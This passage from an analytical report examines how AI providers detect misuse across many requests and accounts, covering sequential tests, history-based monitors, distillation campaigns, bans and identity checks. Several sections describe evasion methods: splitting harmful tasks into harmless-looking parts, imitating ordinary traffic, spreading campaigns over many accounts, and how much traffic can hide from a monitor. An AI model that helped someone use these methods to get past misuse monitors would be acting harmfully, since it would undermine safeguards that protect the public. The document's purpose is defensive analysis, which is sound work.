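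At an α of 1%, the threshold is ln 100, or about 4.6. A user who reaches it has a record 100 times likelier to come from an attacker than from an innocent user. An innocent user has at most a 1% chance of ever producing such a record, however many requests they send. If D is the average evidence that each of an attacker's requests adds to the score, then

mean time to detection ≈ ln(1/α)/D

Take the flag rates from Greenblatt's example, 5% for an attacker's requests and 0.1% for innocent ones. A flag is 50 times likelier from an attacker, so it adds ln 50, or 3.91, to the score. An unflagged request is slightly likelier from an innocent user and subtracts 0.05. The attacker's average evidence per request is therefore

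D = 0.05 × 3.91 − 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.15

and detection at an α of 1% takes about 31 requests.

This estimate is a little optimistic, because the formula assumes that the score lands exactly on the threshold. Each flag raises the score by 3.91, so the score usually overshoots the threshold, and the exact average in this example is about 43 requests. The overshoot also makes the test stricter than intended, so only about 0.2% of innocent users would ever reach the threshold.

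The test acts when a user gets two flags within their first 66 requests, three within the first 144, and so on. Over 100 attempts, it catches 92% of attackers, compared with 74% for the four-flag rule. With a million innocent users and ten attackers, the provider would review about 250 innocent users for each attacker, instead of 2,600. The improvement comes entirely from accounting for how close together the flags are.

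However, that comparison assumes the campaign starts with the account's first request. A user with 1,000 unflagged requests would have a score of about −50, so if they turned to misuse, the test would take a long time to detect it. A common remedy, CUSUM, keeps the score from falling below zero. But then about 6% of innocent users who send 1,000 requests would reach the threshold, a higher share than under the four-flag rule. The provider would have to raise the threshold and accept slower detection.

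The threshold also has to rise when attackers are rare. With a million innocent users, an α of 1% permits up to 10,000 mistakes, while an α of 0.001% permits ten. The time to detection depends on the logarithm of α, so this thousandfold reduction makes detection take only 2.5 times as long. The table applies Wald's formula to several monitors that each flag 0.1% of innocent requests.

| Share of an attacker's requests flagged | Evidence per request (D) | Requests to detection, α = 1% | Requests to detection, α = 0.001% |
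|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 31 | 78 |
| 2% | 0.041 | 112 | 280 |
| 1% | 0.014 | 327 | 818 |
| 0.2% | 0.0004 | 11,900 | 29,800 |

The number of requests needed to detect an attacker depends far more on the quality of the evidence than on how much error is tolerated. If the monitor flags an attacker's requests only twice as often as innocent ones, detection takes thousands of requests, and most campaigns would finish before they were detected.

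Like a strike rule, the test can't distinguish an attacker from a biologist whose ordinary work triggers as many flags. Wald's calculation also assumes that each request provides new evidence. Requests in a blind spot provide none, and ten near-copies of one flagged request provide little more than the first. To do better, a provider needs evidence about the content of the requests as well as whether each was flagged.

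### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues tested this on harmful biology questions that a separate AI model had broken into harmless-looking parts. They first measured how well Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, recognised the parts one at a time. They used AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the harmless-looking parts and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After the researchers retrained it on examples of both, it scored 0.76 and 0.89.

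They then had the detector save each user's 30 most suspicious requests, as rated by the retrained classifier, no matter how old they were. Whenever the user sends a new request, a language model reviews the saved ones. If it classifies the user as malicious, the system denies all of that user's further requests.

Showing the model only the user's latest requests worked well when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but a long run of ordinary requests pushed the older evidence out of view. Showing it the most suspicious requests instead avoids that problem, as long as harmful requests look at least slightly more suspicious than innocent ones.

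The benefit of judging requests together depended on the model. In simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests, doing so raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard, a smaller model that was better at judging requests one at a time but worse at seeing how they fitted together.

An AUC of 0.86 is still much too low for a provider to ban accounts automatically. Suppose that the suspicion scores of attackers and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width. If the provider flagged only 0.1% of innocent users, the detector would catch about 6% of attackers at an AUC of 0.86, compared with 1% at 0.71. The provider would still miss most attackers, though it gets another chance to catch each one as their history grows.

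At a setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases, between 13% and 19% of the memory buffer's alarms were correct as the share of harmful requests ranged from one in ten to one in 4,000. When each request was judged separately, 16% of alarms were correct if one request in ten was harmful, but only 0.3% if one in 1,000 was. The buffer therefore helped most when harmful requests were rare, but at least four in five of its alarms were still false, so reviewers would have to check each one before a ban.

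### Counting what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that a detector should track what a user has received rather than what they asked for. Someone can always give an innocent reason for a request, but the answer shows what they now have.

In Magnet, experts divide each kind of attack into the components it requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks which components the user obtained. Magnet adds these to a permanent list for that user and flags the user once the list covers a set fraction of the components of any one attack. Repeated components and harmless sessions don't change the list, so a user can't use them to hide components already recorded.

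Isak and Dressman first tested whether splitting up a task helps an attacker. They did 1,080 runs with nine models, covering phishing and incendiary devices. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one request, 26% when it was spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread across separate sessions. Models refused less often when they saw only one part of the task. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase in the success rate.

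They then compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session alone. The other searched the user's whole history for the 20 messages most relevant to known attacks and gave those to a language model, much as the buffer does. In the table, recall is the share of attacks the detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The counts and Magnet's precision are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that half of the scenarios were attacks, which fits all the figures.

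| Detector | Recall | Precision | Attacks caught (of 168) | Innocent cases flagged (of 168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most relevant messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 126 | 6 |

Both detectors that looked across sessions caught over 60% more attacks than the one that judged each session alone, so looking across sessions clearly helped. The evidence that Magnet is better than the 20-message detector is much weaker, because Magnet caught only five more attacks and raised only one fewer false alarm.

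A second experiment gives Magnet somewhat more support. Isak and Dressman filled the histories of 100 attacks with copies of one session to see whether repetition would crowd out the other evidence. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the results were erratic, and the 20-message detector did better with five or 15 copies than with none. Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any detector, although Isak and Dressman had argued that it would weaken the one that compresses the history.

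Six false alarms among 168 innocent cases is a rate of 3.6%. At that rate, a service with a million innocent users would wrongly flag about 36,000 of them. The rate might be higher for people with long histories, because Magnet never removes entries from its list. A web developer might obtain a login form, an email template and hosting instructions over several years of honest work, and these are the components Isak and Dressman list for phishing. A real system would probably need old entries to expire, as strikes do, which would make a slow campaign harder to detect.

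Magnet also detects only attacks that an expert has already divided into components. The test covered two kinds of harm and did not include attackers who used multiple accounts or adapted to the detector.

### A simple score for one conversation

Some providers want a check that runs in microseconds without calling another language model. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes one for single conversations. It searches each of the user's messages for suspicious phrases and gives the message a score between 0 and 1. The conversation's score is then

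highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × (number of kinds of match − 1)

with extra points if the scores keep rising or the user keeps repeating nearly the same message. The system blocks the conversation at 0.7.

Corll designed the score to fix a flaw in averaging. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 from the first message to the twentieth, so persistence never triggers an alarm. Under Corll's formula, a conversation of four such messages scores 0.95, while a four-message conversation with a single match of 0.3 scores 0.41.

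On 10,654 conversations, the score caught 90.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of innocent conversations. The recall is less impressive than it sounds because Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from sentences that fit the categories the system searches for. The score caught no attacks in two other collections, where attackers used innocuous language and no single request justified action.

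A false-positive rate of 1.2% per conversation is also high if an alarm triggers anything stronger than a temporary block. Someone who has 100 innocent conversations would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. In the test, 81.5% of alarms were correct, but more than 5% of the conversations were attacks. If only one in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct.

The score accumulates evidence only to a limited extent. Four matching messages out of four get the same score as 40 out of 40, if all are of one kind and equally suspicious. Under Wald's test, the second record would count as ten times as much evidence. Corll's formula detects a persistent user within one conversation better than an average does, but it wouldn't replace a record that grows over months.

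### Recognising a campaign in time

A detector can recognise a campaign and still flag it too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured whether monitors flagged misuse in time, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In each harmful transcript, they marked the stretch between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. A monitor's first flag counted only if it fell within that stretch, because an earlier flag would interrupt work that was still harmless and a later one could not prevent the harm.

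Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on tasks that a user had split into harmless-looking parts. Their best design was very good at recognising these tasks by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.95, but every configuration was poor at raising its first flag at the right moment. A high AUC can therefore make a monitor look much more useful for prevention than it is.

These tasks had between three and 13 requests, with a median of seven, so a monitor would need stronger evidence from each request. By Wald's formula, D would have to be 0.66 instead of 0.15 to detect an attacker within seven requests on average at an α of 1%. A monitor that flags 0.1% of innocent requests would then have to flag about 16% of harmful ones, three times the rate in Greenblatt's example.

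### Linking similar requests across accounts

All of these detectors follow one user or one conversation, so an attacker who divides a campaign among several accounts also divides the evidence. If the provider can't tell from payment details or network addresses that the accounts are connected, it has only the requests as evidence.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that some of the researchers behind the buffer later built for this situation. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form a campaign. Because the language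 model reviews groups only rarely, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

Researchers tested a new monitor on simulated cyberattacks that a controlling program had divided among separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds. With ten innocent conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while interrupting 2.4% to 3.1% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% of campaigns while interrupting 2.7% of innocent conversations.

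With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor. To catch 85%, the new monitor had to interrupt 4.3% of innocent conversations, and the ordinary one 9.0%. Both rates are far too high for bans. A large service also has many more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows.

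The monitor also caught attacks it wasn't designed for. Six red-teamers with full knowledge of how it worked spent two months attacking it under 1,159 user names. People trying to find a jailbreak tended to reuse versions of the same attack even after changing their user name, so the monitor could examine several related attempts together, where an ordinary monitor would have examined a single odd request. Testing an attack on the live service therefore leaves evidence that can outlast the account. The chance of a flag rose as related activity built up across sessions, but within one conversation it stopped rising after the first few thousand words.

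### Campaigns that copy a model

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied the same problem in campaigns that copy an AI model's abilities. In this process, called distillation, the attacker collects the model's answers to many questions and trains a cheaper model on them. Anthropic has reported one such campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The goal differs from building a weapon, but the provider must still find accounts that work together while each looks ordinary.

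Khilar's monitor compares each account's mix of topics with the service's traffic over the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal in similar ways, and checks whether this group is more unusual than the most unusual groups of past weeks. The most reliable version uses only the direction in which each account differs from normal, not the size of the difference. Fifty accounts that all lean slightly towards mathematics can then stand out as a group even though none of them is unusual on its own.

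Comparing a campaign with past groups is necessary because innocent users also act alike. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a company may test a model from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it is more distinctive than every innocent group that week.

Khilar proves a limit on how often a monitor of requests can catch a campaign. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks. A monitor that raises false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can then catch the campaign with probability at most α/π. If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, no monitor of requests can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time.

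### How many coordinated campaigns Khilar caught

Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week, into real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Khilar developed the detectors on one set of weeks, then stopped changing the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks not used in development. The results from the later weeks are more credible than those from the development weeks, where repeated adjustments could have fitted the detectors to the data.

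In the weeks held out from development, the three main detectors caught 86% to 100% of naive campaigns, which only sent questions from a mathematics dataset. The false alarm rate was about 2%, twice the intended rate. In the development weeks, monitors that looked at one account at a time had caught almost none of these campaigns.

Attackers can also imitate ordinary traffic. When the simulated campaigns partly imitated it, the direction-based detector still caught 50% to 96% of them, depending on the test, while the other two detectors caught none. When Khilar made the campaigns resemble ordinary traffic as closely as the theory allows, no detector caught more than 4%.

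Wald's test applies here too, with weeks in place of requests. With a fixed weekly threshold, the detectors usually caught naive campaigns in the first week, but they also raised an alarm in about a quarter of 16-week periods without a campaign. A sequential test that kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% took about three weeks to detect a campaign in the versions Khilar measured.

The alarms identify only part of a campaign. In the development weeks, almost all the accounts one detector flagged belonged to the attacker, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts. The alarms also don't establish intent, because simulated customers who used ten accounts to test a model with standard mathematics questions set off the detectors about as often as the copying campaigns did. A provider could reasonably use such an alarm to start an investigation, but not to ban the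 accounts.

### Small groups among many users

The most serious limitation is that, in the successful tests, attackers held between 14% and 50% of the accounts the monitor examined. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. An attacker with 50 of 100,000 accounts would hold a 0.05% share.

In simulated populations of up to 10,000 accounts, there was still enough evidence to put the attacker's accounts above the threshold if the monitor had known which ones to examine. The detector failed because it picked out other groups first. If payment or network records had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could find 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts by looking for others that behaved similarly. That result assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and used ideal thresholds,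 but it suggests that monitoring requests works better for extending an investigation than for starting one.

A monitor that learns what is normal from recent traffic also depends on that traffic being free of campaign activity. When the past weeks were contaminated, the direction-based detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two detectors did even worse. Khilar recommends keeping fixed copies of older records for comparison.

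### What evasion costs the attacker

Attackers who imitate ordinary users gain less from their requests, because they ask less useful questions. Khilar measured this loss by training a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. The model initially solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. After training on 3,000 answers from an easily detected campaign, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

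That ceiling of 42% is weak evidence about real attackers. It comes from one small model, one subject and two training runs, and the campaigns that escaped detection gained between four and 18 problems out of 400. Khilar also took the answers from existing datasets instead of a live model. When the model in training already had some mathematical skill, 100 answers improved its score by nearly ten points, and imitating ordinary users did not measurably reduce the improvement. Evasion may therefore hold back an attacker who has everything to learn much more than one who needs only a little help.

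The monitoring data also have limits. WildChat records consumer conversations, while large copying campaigns often use the interfaces that providers sell to businesses. Khilar treated each internet address as an account, although people can share an address or use several. The tests left out accounts with very few requests, which a patient attacker might use. Innocent users behaved more alike in the later weeks than in the earlier ones, so a provider would have to measure its own traffic before relying on any of these rates.

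Some attackers don't have to write imitation requests. Anthropic has reported services that pass on real customers' requests, including one that forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If that traffic has the same pattern as ordinary users' traffic, the α/π limit applies, and no monitor that sees only the requests can tell the two apart. Khilar did not simulate such a service and calls doing so the most important experiment still to run.

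### The square-root limit on hidden volume

Khilar also calculates how many useful requests a campaign can hide from an ideal monitor. Suppose that a share p of ordinary requests concern the subject that interests the attacker. An attacker who sends n requests can include pn on that subject without standing out. Each one beyond that makes the attacker's traffic slightly unusual. With x extra requests, the total evidence is approximately

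x²/(2p(1 − p)n)

Doubling the extra requests therefore quadruples the evidence. On average, Wald's test detects the campaign when the evidence reaches ln(1/α), which gives a limit of

x ≈ √(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

In Khilar's example, 1.48% of ordinary requests are about the right kind of mathematics, and the attacker sends 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks, or 19,680 in all. About 291 of these could be on the subject without attracting attention. At an α of 1%, at most about 51 more could be on the subject, which would raise the share of useful requests only from 1.48% to 1.74%.

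Sending more traffic is an inefficient way to hide a campaign, because the number of extra useful requests it can hide grows only with the square root of its total requests. Four times as many requests would hide only twice as many extra useful ones, about 103. The limit is an average, so some campaigns that stay within it would be caught sooner and others later.

For a misuse campaign, the most important number is p, the share of ordinary requests that are of the kind the attacker needs. An attacker who needs 100 answers on a subject that makes up 1.48% of ordinary traffic can stay within the 291 requests that would look normal. But if only one ordinary request in 100,000 is of the needed kind (an invented figure), the exact version of Khilar's bound allows fewer than three useful requests among the 19,680. (The approximation above is too rough for such small numbers.) History-based detection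 should therefore work much better against requests that almost no innocent person makes than against routine laboratory or programming questions.

Both calculations assume that the monitor recognises every request on the subject and that the accounts to watch are already known. If they aren't, the attacker can hide among innocent users with the same interest. In WildChat, about 0.25% of accounts in a given week were used mainly for this kind of mathematics. On a service with 100,000 accounts, that would be 250, and Khilar calculates that an attacker could add about 14 more without an ideal monitor detecting them within twelve weeks. The number of accounts an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the service's size, so a service with four times as many users could hide twice as many.

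## What a ban takes away from the attacker

The formulas so far assume that the campaign ends at the first ban. But a ban may close only one of an attacker's accounts, and the attacker keeps any answers already saved. An attacker who opens another account can therefore continue from the same point. The effect of a ban depends on how much access the provider removes at once and whether it recognises the attacker later.

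### From a closed account to a police investigation

Providers can respond to a confirmed violation at several levels.

| Provider's action | What the attacker loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Closes one account | That account | Other accounts, existing or new |
| Closes all linked accounts | Every account the provider connects with the first | New accounts that the provider fails to connect |
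| Excludes an identified person | Any service that requires proof of that person's identity | Services without identity checks, and other providers |
| Refers the case to the police | Possibly the freedom to continue at all | Answers already received, until investigators act |

Account linking can identify accounts that would never trigger a monitor. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small freelance team that was developing weapons software and was apparently tied to a Russian university. The team used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so their requests alone would have given no reason to close them.

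Linking accounts to the same attacker is harder when the attacker uses another company's product built on the provider's model. OpenAI suggests that these companies derive each end user's safety identifier from an email address or an internal user ID, which ties the identifier to an account rather than a person. The identifier also doesn't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces unless the company that built the product sends the same value to each.

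A ban can fail to keep out even one person acting alone. In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account after an automated system detected it and human reviewers examined it. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the killer had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect the second account until the killer's name became public.

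OpenAI had also decided in June not to inform the police, because its reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today, under criteria that don't require a user to mention a target, method or date. The case shows that a person acting alone can evade a ban for months without OpenAI noticing. It doesn't show how often OpenAI's system works, because a returning user whom the company stops rarely makes the news, and it involved a risk of violence rather than a campaign for technical help.

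### Keeping the answers

Suppose an attacker needs k useful answers and has m accounts, and moves to the next account whenever the provider bans one. Attempts that produce neither a useful answer nor a ban only cause delay. Each remaining attempt produces a useful answer with probability p = u/(u + d) and a ban with probability 1 − p. The attacker keeps every useful answer after a ban, so the campaign succeeds if the k-th useful answer comes before the m-th ban.

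If j bans come before the last useful answer, they can fall among the earlier answers in C(k + j − 1, j) different orders, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each order has probability p^k × (1 − p)^j. The attacker can afford anything from 0 to m − 1 bans, so

survival = Σ C(k + j − 1, j) × p^k × (1 − p)^j, summed from j = 0 to m − 1

Statisticians call this the negative binomial distribution. With one account, only the first term remains, and it is the race formula from before.

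The table shows the formula's results for the campaign of 20 useful answers, with u at 10% and d at 1%. The right-hand column shows what the results would be if each ban wiped out the attacker's progress.

| Accounts | Success if the attacker keeps the answers | Success if every ban erased them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 42% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 38% |
| 5 | 94% | 55% |

In this example, an attacker who needs 20 useful answers is banned twice on average before getting them (k × d/u), so three accounts are enough about two times in three. Greenblatt's example, with 100 answers and a 5% detection rate, is just as sensitive to the number of accounts. The attacker's chance of success is 0.6% with one account, 11% with three, 40% with five and 95% with ten.

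The attacker does lose some progress when an account is banned. They may have to explain the project again, and an agent that was halfway through a task may have to restart it. The formula also assumes that d is the same on every account. It could be higher on later ones because the provider has learned what to look for. After banning a Russian procurement manager who was sourcing restricted goods, Anthropic added monitoring to catch attempts to open new accounts. But d could be lower if the provider doesn't link the new account to the old one, because history-based detection then starts from an empty record.

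### The chance that a ban ends the campaign

Let ℓ be the probability that a ban ends the whole campaign, because the provider links the attacker's accounts and keeps recognising new ones, or identifies the person and shuts them out. If the attacker can open as many accounts as they like, each attempt brings a useful answer with probability u and a campaign-ending ban with probability ℓd. After anything else, including an ordinary ban, the attacker continues. The race formula then becomes

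survival = (u/(u + ℓd))^k

The next table combines this with a limited number of accounts, again for 20 answers with u at 10% and d at 1%.

| Accounts available | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 0.1 | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 42% | 39% | 28% | 15% |
| 3 | 68% | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| 5 | 94% | 79% | 38% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% | 38% | 15% |

In this model, linking accounts matters as much as detecting requests, because with unlimited accounts only the product ℓd affects the result. When ℓ is 0.1, doubling either ℓ or d lowers the attacker's chance from 82% to 67%. Raising ℓ from 0.1 to 1 helps the provider as much as raising d from 1% to 10%, but raising d that much would probably cause many more false alarms. Linking also causes mistakes, because colleagues or relatives who share a network or a payment card can look like one person.

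In this example, the attacker's chance of success falls to 50% when about 35% of bans end the campaign. Even if linking made every ban end the campaign (ℓ = 1), the attacker would still have a 15% chance. To reduce that chance to 1%, the provider would also need a detection rate of at least 2.6%.

An average ℓ can mislead in the same way as an average detection rate. If the provider shuts out half of all attackers at their first ban and never shuts out the rest, ℓ averages 0.5, but 57% of attackers succeed, compared with 38% when ℓ is 0.5 for every attacker. The attackers who are hardest to link are probably also the best organised.

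For harms that grow with volume, an attacker who keeps returning after bans collects u/(ℓd) useful answers on average before a final ban ends the campaign. In the example, that is 10 answers if every ban is final and 100 if one in ten is final.

### Campaigns that replaced their banned accounts

The largest known cases of attackers returning after bans are the distillation campaigns against Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed three of them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The three campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The companies bought access through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

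The average of 670 exchanges per account puts a rough ceiling on the detection rate. If Anthropic banned each of the 24,000 accounts once, it issued one ban for every 670 exchanges, a rate of 0.15%. The rate was lower if some accounts escaped a ban. Anthropic may also have closed many accounts together at the end of an investigation, in which case this rate is a poor measure of the risk of any single request.

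Later campaigns varied widely. Lawfare reported Anthropic's figures for one campaign run by operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and Anthropic published figures for others in September. The counts in the table are approximate.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (reported in February) | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 |
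| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 270 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 771,000 | 2,800 |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, so the ban didn't end the campaign. In the formula, the whole banned pool counts as one account.

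Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. In the February cases it used network addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other records attached to requests, and it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. But identifying the organisations did not keep them out. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many as it had attributed to the company in February. Moonshot also returned, with over 23 million exchanges between May and July.

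Even a ban that works perfectly at one company may only move the campaign to another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes campaigns that spread across several providers and cloud platforms and switch automatically when one route closes. The agencies urge AI companies to compare activity across their services. For the attacker, ℓ is the chance of losing access to every model good enough for the job, and one company's enforcement can't guarantee that loss.

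### Organised groups and lone novices

These cases suggest that ℓ is close to zero for a well-funded group when a provider bans single accounts, and low even when it bans thousands at once. Bans then add to the group's expenses, but it can keep going until it has what it wants.

We can't estimate ℓ for a lone novice from these cases. The distillers had money, staff and resellers whose business was replacing accounts. They needed millions of answers, and most of their requests looked harmless individually, so they had good reason to build an operation that could keep running despite bans. A novice who wants 20 answers about a weapon may have only one payment card and one set of documents, and has more to fear from the police. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that ℓ is below 1 for individuals too, but neither O’Leary nor Anthropic gives the share of banned users who return.

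Resellers also let customers who can't replace banned accounts themselves rely on an organised group that can. But one discovery can cut off all of a reseller's customers. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, partly because the operator logged in through proxies shared with a banned group of accounts.

A biological case from May 2026 lies between the two extremes. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned all the accounts it could connect with the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic, and shared its findings with other AI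 companies and governments. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

After the ban, the operator changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from other companies, while Claude still helped write the platform's code and edit research documents. The blocks seem to have done more than the ban to keep Claude out of the most sensitive work. This fits the formula, in which the attacker eventually succeeds when ℓ is close to zero, unless u is also close to zero.

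### Identity checks in Greenblatt's plan

Greenblatt's plan relies on passport checks to bring ℓ close to 1. Knowing customers' identities would also make prosecution possible. The company would consider suing banned customers for breach of contract, and would take connections to them into account when checking later applicants.

The attacker's odds depend heavily on how often a ban ends the campaign. If he has unlimited accounts, his chance of getting 100 answers rises from 0.6% to 7% if only half of bans end the campaign, and to 59% if one in ten does.

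Identity checks limit each person to one account, but Greenblatt's attackers are a small team. If five members each pass the check, the team has five accounts and a 40% chance of succeeding. This makes his suggestion that the company might also ban close associates, at least temporarily, more important than it looks. Such bans would also affect innocent colleagues and relatives, which is a good reason to make them temporary while someone investigates.

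US law requires banks to form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites this rule as an example and suggests that AI developers could similarly vet people before giving them access to capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses.

### Identity checks in practice

In 2026, providers verify the identity of some users but not most. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a physical government document and take a live selfie when using certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that the company introduced this for a "small number of cases". Anthropic also requires proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such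 as resale of access, and bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. This can stop a reseller's account before anyone has proved what its customers were doing.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out a rule close to Greenblatt's, under which a person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. In 2025, an earlier, looser version let one document verify a new organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). However, someone who fails OpenAI's check keeps their existing access, so the check can keep a banned person out of the restricted models and features, but not out of the ordinary service.

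OpenAI is stricter about access to its most sensitive capabilities. Individual security researchers who want fewer restrictions need to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* also lists a paid plan and a hardware security key (a physical device for logging in) as requirements. Members who don't meet the login requirements return to standard access.

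An identity check fails if someone else takes over the account with a stolen access key. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole access keys for AI services from the companies they broke into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account's owner then would punish the victim without identifying the thief.

For biology, OpenAI vets organisations, and its *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to describe their organisation and what they intend to do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, has been available worldwide to eligible organisations since September. This is the nearest thing to Greenblatt's separate biology service, except that OpenAI vets institutions instead of passport holders. An institution can supervise its staff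 and has a reputation to lose, but vetting it doesn't show what everyone who works there intends.

### What identity checks cost

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user, so checking everyone on a biology service with 10,000 users would cost less than $20,000. Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and answering them for people with suitable credentials, which range from a basic ID check for moderate risks to a biosafety certificate for high ones.

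Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. The share of users affected could be much larger, since many people occasionally ask such a question. If each request independently had a 0.85% chance of being about pathogens, 57% of users would have to verify their identity within 100 requests. They would have to do so only once, but some would refuse to provide a passport and go without the answer.

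Privacy is a more serious problem. A system that ties real names to requests allows surveillance, and a leak would expose both the names and the requests, as Wybitul acknowledges. Anthropic leaves the identity documents and selfies with Persona, an outside company, and promises not to train models on them. This keeps the images off Anthropic's own systems but puts many people's documents in one place. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that the US Government Accountability Office had warned about concentrating identity data with vendors in this way.

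Strict checks also shut out honest people. A researcher may live in a country that doesn't issue the required certificate, and Wybitul recommends manual approval for such cases. OpenAI's biology programme for institutions is open only to those that have service agreements with the company. An independent biologist may find it easier to prove who they are than to get an institution to vouch for them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

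A provider that doesn't check identities can make new accounts less useful instead. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses online communities in which anyone can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned trust, but this penalises honest newcomers. The equivalent on an AI service would be to refuse sensitive requests from new accounts until they had built up an ordinary record. A banned attacker who returned would then have a lower u, but so would every honest new user.

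## Time lost to bans and time lost before detection

A ban only delays an attacker who can replace the account. That delay can still prevent harm, because most people eventually give up. But if the provider takes a week to confirm a flag, the attacker may spend that week collecting answers.

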